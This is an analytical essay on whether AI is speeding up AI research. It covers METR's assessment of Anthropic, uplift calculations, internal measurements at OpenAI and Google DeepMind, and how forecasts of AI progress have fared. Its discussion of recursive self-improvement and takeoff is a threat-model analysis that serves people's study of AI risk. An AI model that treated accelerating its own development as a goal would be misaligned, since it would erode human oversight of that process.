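The earlier period starts almost exactly when Epoch AI's index began rising faster, so it already includes the near-doubling of the pace in 2024. If the AECI followed a similar path, a further 1.9-fold speedup would make progress about three and a half times as fast as in 2022 and 2023.

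The new figure is also close to the bottom of the 1.86–4.3 range that Anthropic gave when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, so evidence from another half year of models has ruled out the most dramatic interpretations of that launch.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz acknowledges that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that the scores of newer internal models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published shortly before.

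The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the scores under one method of analysis. Across the other methods METR tried, the factor ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes the newest scores less precise.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case its progress before October 2025 would have been faster than it appears, and 1.9 would be too high. If the current pace is 28 points a year, a factor of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year, while a factor of 1.4 implies 20.

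The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Other companies held the record for much of the earlier period, and tuning would have inflated their scores. As Anthropic's models caught up, a trend line through all companies' scores would therefore rise too slowly, and 1.9 would be closer to the truth. If so, Anthropic's models should outperform competitors with the same index score on tasks no company has tuned for.

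Both figures could also be right, if Anthropic sped up more than the rest of the industry. It had been behind the record on Epoch AI's index, and a company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier for a while, partly by adopting methods that others have shown to work.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Their judgement applies to well-specified tasks and takes account of the redacted evidence as well as the AECI. METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. A factor of 1.3 would add less than four months of progress per year, while a factor of 3 would add two years.

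### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the share is 80% and progress is twice as fast as before, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

METR is confident that training computation did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. It is less sure what caused the acceleration in late 2025, when factors other than AI probably contributed. Reinforcement learning may be one of them, since it made progress easier for a given amount of research. Such an advance raises the pace temporarily, until researchers use up the easiest gains. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that several causes may have started the acceleration, but AI is probably the main reason it has lasted. The total pace can stay the same while its cause changes, so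 the AECI cannot show when AI became the main cause.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". People still direct the research, so the current speed-up comes mostly from people getting more done with AI.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

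Cotra's estimate that doubled progress requires a labour uplift of about ten rests on three assumptions.

She assumes that algorithms are only one input to capability and that training computation, the other, keeps growing at its old rate. Better algorithms must then supply all the extra progress. If s is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, doubling the overall pace requires

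speed-up of algorithmic progress = 1 + 1 ÷ s

If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

Cotra also assumes that experiments matter as much as labour for improving algorithms, and that the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before. Under her square-root rule, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times faster then requires a labour uplift of 2.5², or 6.25.

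Finally, she assumes that ideas get harder to find, an effect that builds up over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that each normal year of algorithmic progress doubles the labour needed for further progress, and that normal growth in staff and chips just makes up for this. At 2.5 times the normal speed, six months bring 15 months of algorithmic progress. Growth in staff and chips offsets six of those months, but the other nine raise the labour needed by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68. The required uplift is then 6.25 × 1.68 = 10.5. After a full year, it would be about 18.

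The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the invented rate at which ideas get harder.

| Changed assumption | Speed-up of algorithms due to AI | Labour uplift at the start | Labour uplift after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Algorithms supply half of normal progress, not two-thirds | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Labour counts for a third of research, not half | 2.5 | 15.6 | 26 |
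| Labour counts for 55% of research | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| AI caused 80% of the speed-up, not all of it | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Progress is 1.4 times as fast, not twice | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The estimate depends heavily on how much progress has sped up and how much of the speedup AI caused, and METR is unsure about both. Cotra notes that her figure fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say AI gives them an uplift of about 12. Reasonable assumptions produce estimates from about 3 to 26, so the match is weak confirmation, especially since such self-reports tend to be too high.

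An uplift of ten is a larger gain than replacing each researcher with a team of ten, because the team's members have to coordinate and so get less than ten times as much valuable work done per hour. Cotra compares the uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, no matter how many people it hired.

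### More experiments need more chips

Cotra's calculation leaves out any increase in the computing power Anthropic used for experiments. The company had good reason to buy more or move some from other uses, because extra computing power becomes more valuable when AI lets researchers test many more ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for this increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

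His argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

If AI raises effective labour by some factor and the company increases its research computing by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and computing for 45%. Of METR's 80%, AI would then account for 44 percentage points and computing for 36. AI would also initially have to raise labour only 2.5-fold to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, provided that Anthropic gave its researchers 2.5 times the computing power they would otherwise have had.

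METR's confidence about training computation does not settle this, because a company can run many more experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. Some of METR's interviews suggest that researchers can now try more ideas. One researcher said people could "spam 10 ideas" to see what worked, and another said that ideas and computing power were now the only bottlenecks.

Tadepalli's weakest assumption is that extra computing power always costs the same. A company that wants much more of it has to pay higher prices or take chips from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, reports that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. That would be a steep rise, but Tadepalli infers the additional experiments from Anthropic's incentives,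 not from its records, and the public evidence does not show how much research computing grew.

AI could also be partly responsible for the extra chips, since it made them worth buying. But whether the acceleration needed those chips matters for the question of takeoff. A process that requires ever more chips can go no faster than companies can obtain them, while one driven by AI labour alone could continue even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

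### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. With a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if the loop as a whole is strong enough.

He finds the evidence for the first link much stronger than he had expected, because a moderate rise in model ability brought a large rise in useful labour. On the second, he argues that the pace doubled without faster growth in computing power, which rules out the view that a shortage of chips would cancel most of the benefit of AI labour. The shortage could still become a serious constraint later. His inference depends on computing power not having grown faster, so if Tadepalli is right about research computing, the result is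 weaker evidence of what labour can do on its own.

Davidson finds the third link slightly stronger because recent research produced more progress than he expected, partly thanks to reinforcement learning. However, some algorithms may work only at larger scales, so progress could slow if training runs stopped growing. He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, but that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". Even without continued acceleration, automation could make progress two to three times as fast.

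METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. The AECI result compares one rate of progress before October 2025 with one rate after it, so it does not show whether the pace is still rising. The factor of 1.9 between the two rates could come from a single lasting increase or from a pace that climbed throughout the year, as it would in a takeoff.

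### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Three months before METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic described its own acceleration more cautiously. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and internal systems. Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, as it had in February, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests were saturated.

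METR could also read the private version, where Anthropic sounded less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 for the pace of research. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

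No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the disagreement is about wording. Anthropic's statement accurately described its central estimate. But readers could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97, and under Anthropic's safety policy, AI's contribution counts as a dramatic acceleration once it reaches a factor of 2. In the public version, Anthropic left out that it could not tell whether the factor was above or below 2.

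METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had criticised the February edition of the Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, which is the situation the November findings describe.

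The August and November figures measure different things, though both are close to two. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR's headline figure is the current pace of progress relative to an earlier one. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier pace, so AI has made it 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. On those numbers, Anthropic's "not yet" would have been correct even in October.

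### What outsiders cannot check

Critics of the assessment have a strong case about the redacted evidence, particularly the evidence on what caused the acceleration. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it, so seeing it might make an outsider less confident. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

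METR also disclosed two possible sources of bias. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR depends on companies for access, and they could stop inviting it if it criticises redactions. However, it is funded by donations, and it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

The study covers only one company, so it cannot show that AI development in general has doubled in speed. The factor of 1.4 for all developers is a reason to doubt that it has. But a takeoff could start at one leading company, with AI improving itself ever faster there, and this might not show in the industry average for some time.

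The restriction to well-specified tasks is harder to dismiss, because METR is uncertain how well AECI scores reflect ability on less clearly specified work. Defenders can reply that much AI research is also well specified, which supports the claim that AI helps researchers but not the claim that it helps equally with all their work.

METR has begun testing a method that avoids some of these problems. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

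In February, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. If that was right, and if the 1.8-fold gain from Fable 5 applied to all their work, the uplift would have reached 3.6 by June. Another gain of the same size would have raised it to about 6.5 by October, below Cotra's figure of ten but within the range of her method. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the February estimate is a self-report and the 1.8 comes from a single task that is unusually easy to score. The pilot does show how outsiders could measure uplift without confidential data, since they can repeat it with any company's public models and with tasks that require more judgement.

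## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured inside their own companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also measured how AI affects their own research, and neither has reported a speed-up as clear as the one METR found at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents far more than they did at the start of 2026, but it is less clear whether the company's models have improved faster as a result. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its research, but in November its chief called AI's help a major factor in the company's recent gains.

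### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

In 2026, OpenAI published two studies of its own research, both titled *Research acceleration*. The first, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", came out on 6 September. The second, subtitled "The jagged frontier", came out on 18 November and sorts its measurements into inputs, process and outputs.

The use of AI agents grew more than any other input. In January, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, median use had passed $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and by October it had reached $2,400. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that researchers at the 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day in October, about twice as much as in September. OpenAI cautioned that a switch to more expensive models may explain part of the increase.

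Agents' running time grew more slowly than spending. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher for October. An agent's workday is not equivalent to a researcher's, because the agent may spend it watching a training run or pursuing an approach that fails.

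OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI. Every category grew between January and August. Code was the largest category in January and kept growing, as did technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. Agents became good at fixing faults in OpenAI's research software. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with such faults, and one team stopped holding them.

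OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In interviews for the November study, researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop".

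The November study also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Someone who values 60 people with agents as much as 100 without them credits the agents with a labour uplift of 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's square-root rule, the answer about computing power implies an uplift of 100 ÷ 70, or about 1.4.

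Under the same rule, these uplifts would make algorithms improve 20% to 29% faster. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, overall AI progress would be 13% to 19% faster. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but these suggest that agents help OpenAI's researchers substantially without coming close to doubling the pace of progress.

### Success on delegated tasks

OpenAI also estimated how often agents, without human help, finish the tasks that researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

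OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the agents. The effect could be large, because success varies by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without the agents getting better at either.

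The bias could also go the other way. Researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement.

We can convert OpenAI's figures into rough time horizons using METR's method, which fits a curve to success rates. For the table, we assume the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of the endpoints of each range.

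| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but it is much less certain because it lies far outside the range of the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16.

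### Code, experiments and better models

Agents have greatly increased the amount of code that OpenAI's researchers produce. In a LessWrong post on the November charts, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) puts the increase in lines of code per contributor at about eightfold, roughly the same as Anthropic's. But the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

In September, OpenAI had reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but noted that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. A shortage of computing power could explain why experiments have not kept up with code. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and in the following week the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.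 Researchers evidently had other uses for the processors ready, which suggests that a shortage of processors was limiting their work.

The number of experiments stayed flat while the amount of code grew eightfold. Research could still be accelerating if researchers are running larger experiments or choosing better ones.

Faster coding need not speed up a whole project by much. If coding takes up a share s of the work behind a software release, and AI makes it three times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, then

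speed-up of releases = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ 3)

This is about 1.3 if coding makes up a third of the work. Even if coding took no time, releases would come only 1.5 times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. OpenAI similarly expects that the AI research tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

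The strongest sign of faster progress at OpenAI comes from pre-training. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code held back from training. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gave to the token that came next, so lower values mean better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token therefore used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17% a year.

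This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast, because log-perplexity has no fixed relationship to ability and the faster trend covers less than a year. A larger model would predict the sample better, and so would one trained on more code of the same kind.

The timing also makes it unlikely that AI's own ideas started the faster trend. The researchers OpenAI interviewed said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came from people. They said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. AI may still have helped people carry out their own ideas sooner. If the researchers are right about GPT-6.2 Astra, AI has since begun to contribute ideas as well as help carry them out.

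OpenAI also tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch AI's public version, OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, long before agents could have contributed much. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread that now also covers METR's 2026 assessment, points out that Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025 instead. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups and that Anthropic adopted it later.

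Grendel1209 raises a similar doubt for a different reason. If AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a comparable effect, because its models are not far behind and its researchers use agents heavily.

Neither argument refutes METR, which allowed for other causes at the start of Anthropic's speed-up and saw confidential evidence about what has sustained it since. But OpenAI's faster pace lasted through 2025 with little help from agents, so a year-long speed-up at Anthropic is not enough to show that AI is sustaining it.

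### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

In an interview that the *Financial Times* published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality and faster release of the recent Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He meant AI systems that help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find faults. He did not claim that the process runs without people, and said Google would keep human oversight.

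The two accounts are mostly compatible, because AI can contribute a lot to each new model without making progress much faster than before. If Google's researchers get about as much help as the OpenAI survey implies, progress would be 13% to 19% faster than without AI. On an index that normally rises by 14 points a year, that is an extra two or three points, about the usual uncertainty in a single model's score. An analyst could easily miss that difference in the index, even though the researchers would notice the help every day. AI's help might also have made up for a slowdown elsewhere, leaving the pace unchanged.

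Companies can also release models more often without improving their abilities any faster. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, but these were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, not successive generations.

The two accounts still differ on how much AI's help mattered. The October report covered Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was describing the whole Gemini 4 series. The three later models might have benefited more from AI than Argon did, but a large change in five weeks seems unlikely. Google also benefits from a finding of no significant acceleration, which keeps it below the acceleration threshold in its own safety policy. A chief executive talking to a financial newspaper, on the other hand, has reason to make his company's progress sound self-reinforcing. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a formal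 risk assessment rather than an interview.

### Benchmark horizons and real work

Naam found that, at 80% success, time horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. He takes this to mean that forecasters greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons to get the benchmark side of these ratios. He puts the best benchmark horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. That makes the internal horizons about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by the company's October success rates.

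If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same internal horizons, their benchmark horizons are a little over six hours. These are much shorter than 26.7 hours because Naam matched them to the companies' own models instead of using the best estimate for the whole field.

The smaller ratios also fit METR's own results better. METR puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and at that ratio Astra's 80% horizon would be about 7 hours, near the figure Naam used. At the ratio of 14 that METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, it would be just under 3 hours, and OpenAI's gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 14-fold. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would be two-thirds of Astra's 50% horizon, a much larger share than for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The ratios of 133 and 177 therefore probably reflect the extrapolation more than real work.

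One of the three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the right measure to convert into time horizons. This matters for the exact ratios, but the gap is large even without the index. METR's 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is 18 times the 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes that OpenAI's October figures imply. Naam also compares the companies' data with the *AI 2027* scenario, whose horizons are 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones.

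Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so. This leaves room for another objection, that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. For its internal horizon to match the benchmarks, Anthropic would need a lead of roughly 33-fold, which is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's latest rate. On Epoch AI's index, its best model is roughly level with OpenAI's.

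The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is more serious. A researcher may ask for something no one could do, perhaps because the data is missing or the request rests on a wrong idea. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete only 80% of them. If 15% were impossible, the agents' success rates on the remaining tasks in October would be 54% and 41%, and their 80% horizon would be 34 minutes instead of 16. That alone would halve Naam's ratio for OpenAI.

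OpenAI's measurements also differ from METR's in other ways. OpenAI's November figures include only tasks that agents finished without intervention, but researchers often step in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September study involved at least one intervention, and some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway. METR also times people who are new to a project, so the same work would count as longer in METR's tests than at OpenAI.

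These corrections would reduce the gap considerably but probably not close it. One reason, METR (2026) suggested in July, is that agents might solve many textbook problems well but still be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use. Naam likewise notes that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.

Naam's claim that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasters expect is less secure. It rests on the 80% horizon, which is the hardest to estimate from OpenAI's data. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. Changes in what researchers delegate could have distorted either horizon estimate.

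Naam (2026) concludes more broadly that AI is not close to takeoff. In his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On Forethought's scale, where the loop sustains itself if r is 1, that would mean an r of 0.1 to 0.2. Even at 0.2, each doubling of software efficiency would take 16 times as long as the last. Naam's estimate is far more pessimistic than Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6, but he says that he could be wrong and that the question needs better data.

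## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Many older forecasts of AI progress can now be checked, although nobody can yet tell whether Naam or Davidson is closer to the truth about AI's feedback loop. Most of these forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, including those by people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. The forecasts that predicted progress too early came mainly from company leaders and from the AI Futures Project, the small research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. That group has since moved its dates later and then earlier again.

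### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) about threats to humanity. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

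Both groups also underestimated scores on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models drove all four, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

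The medal surprised forecasters, but it should have been less surprising to anyone who had followed the models that year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The coach of the US team rated those five between 5 and 25 for difficulty and the unsolved one at 50. A year earlier, Google's AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, and in May its Deep Think model had solved one rated 30. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, and if the 2025 one had, both companies might have missed gold. The systems' main advance was in reliability, since each had only one attempt and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

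### Staying with the old trend

Forecasts about research mathematics were even further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported a median forecast from 339 experts of a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after that paper was published.

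Todd had joined the same panel and also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. He blames this partly on choosing a forecast between the slow trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, because he wasn't sure the faster one would last. He also misread low scores. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks more like going from 10% to 12%.

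Ajeya Cotra made a similar compromise when she forecast METR's time horizon. On 14 January 2026, the best measured model was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Using only a four-month doubling time would have given about 49 hours.

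Three weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, each of which would take a person more than eight hours. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast looked much too low and guessed over 100 hours instead. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September, so her January median was too low. But at METR's latest doubling time, the horizon would be only about 80 hours at the end of December. Her March guess may turn out too high because it put a lot of weight on one large jump.

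### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, with the results at the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
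| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Epoch AI suggests that many people's Cybench forecasts were wrong because they reasoned about how hard the benchmark was instead of extrapolating from past scores. The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Even starting from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth many respondents expected would have produced at most $19 billion.

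Half of the respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts for 2025 were no more accurate than those of respondents who expected this to happen later. An accurate forecast of next year's benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about takeoff.

### Dates that came too soon

In March 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At the end of 2025, the best AI models still failed at half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. By then Musk expected AGI in 2026 and AI that surpassed all humans combined by 2030, each a year later than he had first predicted.

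Musk gave no test for either prediction and no probability beyond "probably". Someone who chooses the measure afterwards can nearly always find one on which the prediction came true. When Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, he pointed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an extraordinary result but not one he had named as his test. In the same month, none of the six models Epoch AI tried met the standard it sets for its own employees.

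Todd finds that company leaders were generally too optimistic, but only slightly. He suggests that things they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is far easier to check. It draws on extrapolated trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In its scenario, AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent over the course of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year but thought the real date would probably be later. Both can be true because the most likely year can still have a probability far below 50%. They added a note about this in November 2025, after many readers had taken the title as a firm prediction.

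*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored the scenario by its pace, where 100% means that events kept to its schedule. In the scenario, the leading company's value rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, taking about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 points by the middle of 2025 instead of the predicted 13. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule.

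In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The scenario's takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from December 2027 to the middle of 2029, and at 75%, from August 2027 to December 2028.

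The method of averaging changes these figures as much as half a year of new data did. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. An average over individual predictions gave 75% in February, and their median was 84%. The time horizon could count as 4% ahead of schedule or 34% behind, because the curve published with the scenario contained an error and rose faster than the forecasters' model. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported all these versions.

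The blogger titotal complained that the model behind the dates lacked both a strong conceptual justification and validation against existing data. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes this complaint and replies that the group had never asked people to trust the model completely and had used other evidence too. The scenario's record supports both sides to some extent. It was closer to events than most expert surveys, but a fast forecast could do well in a period of fast progress even if the model behind it was poor.

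### The slowdown that did not come

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* warned that the rapid gains from reasoning training might slow within about a year. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason with ten times as much computation as it had used for o1 four months earlier, while total training computation was growing only about fourfold a year. Once reasoning training made up most of the total, it could grow no faster than the total.

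DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, had used roughly 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for its reasoning training. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, about 170 times as many. If the computation used for reasoning training grew tenfold every four months, it would grow a thousandfold in a year, while the total would grow fourfold. The gap would therefore shrink 250-fold per year and close in about 11 months.

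Epoch AI said that progress in AI reasoning models "may slow down", but that better data and algorithms might keep it going. TechRepublic left out this uncertainty in its 2025 headline, *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst*.

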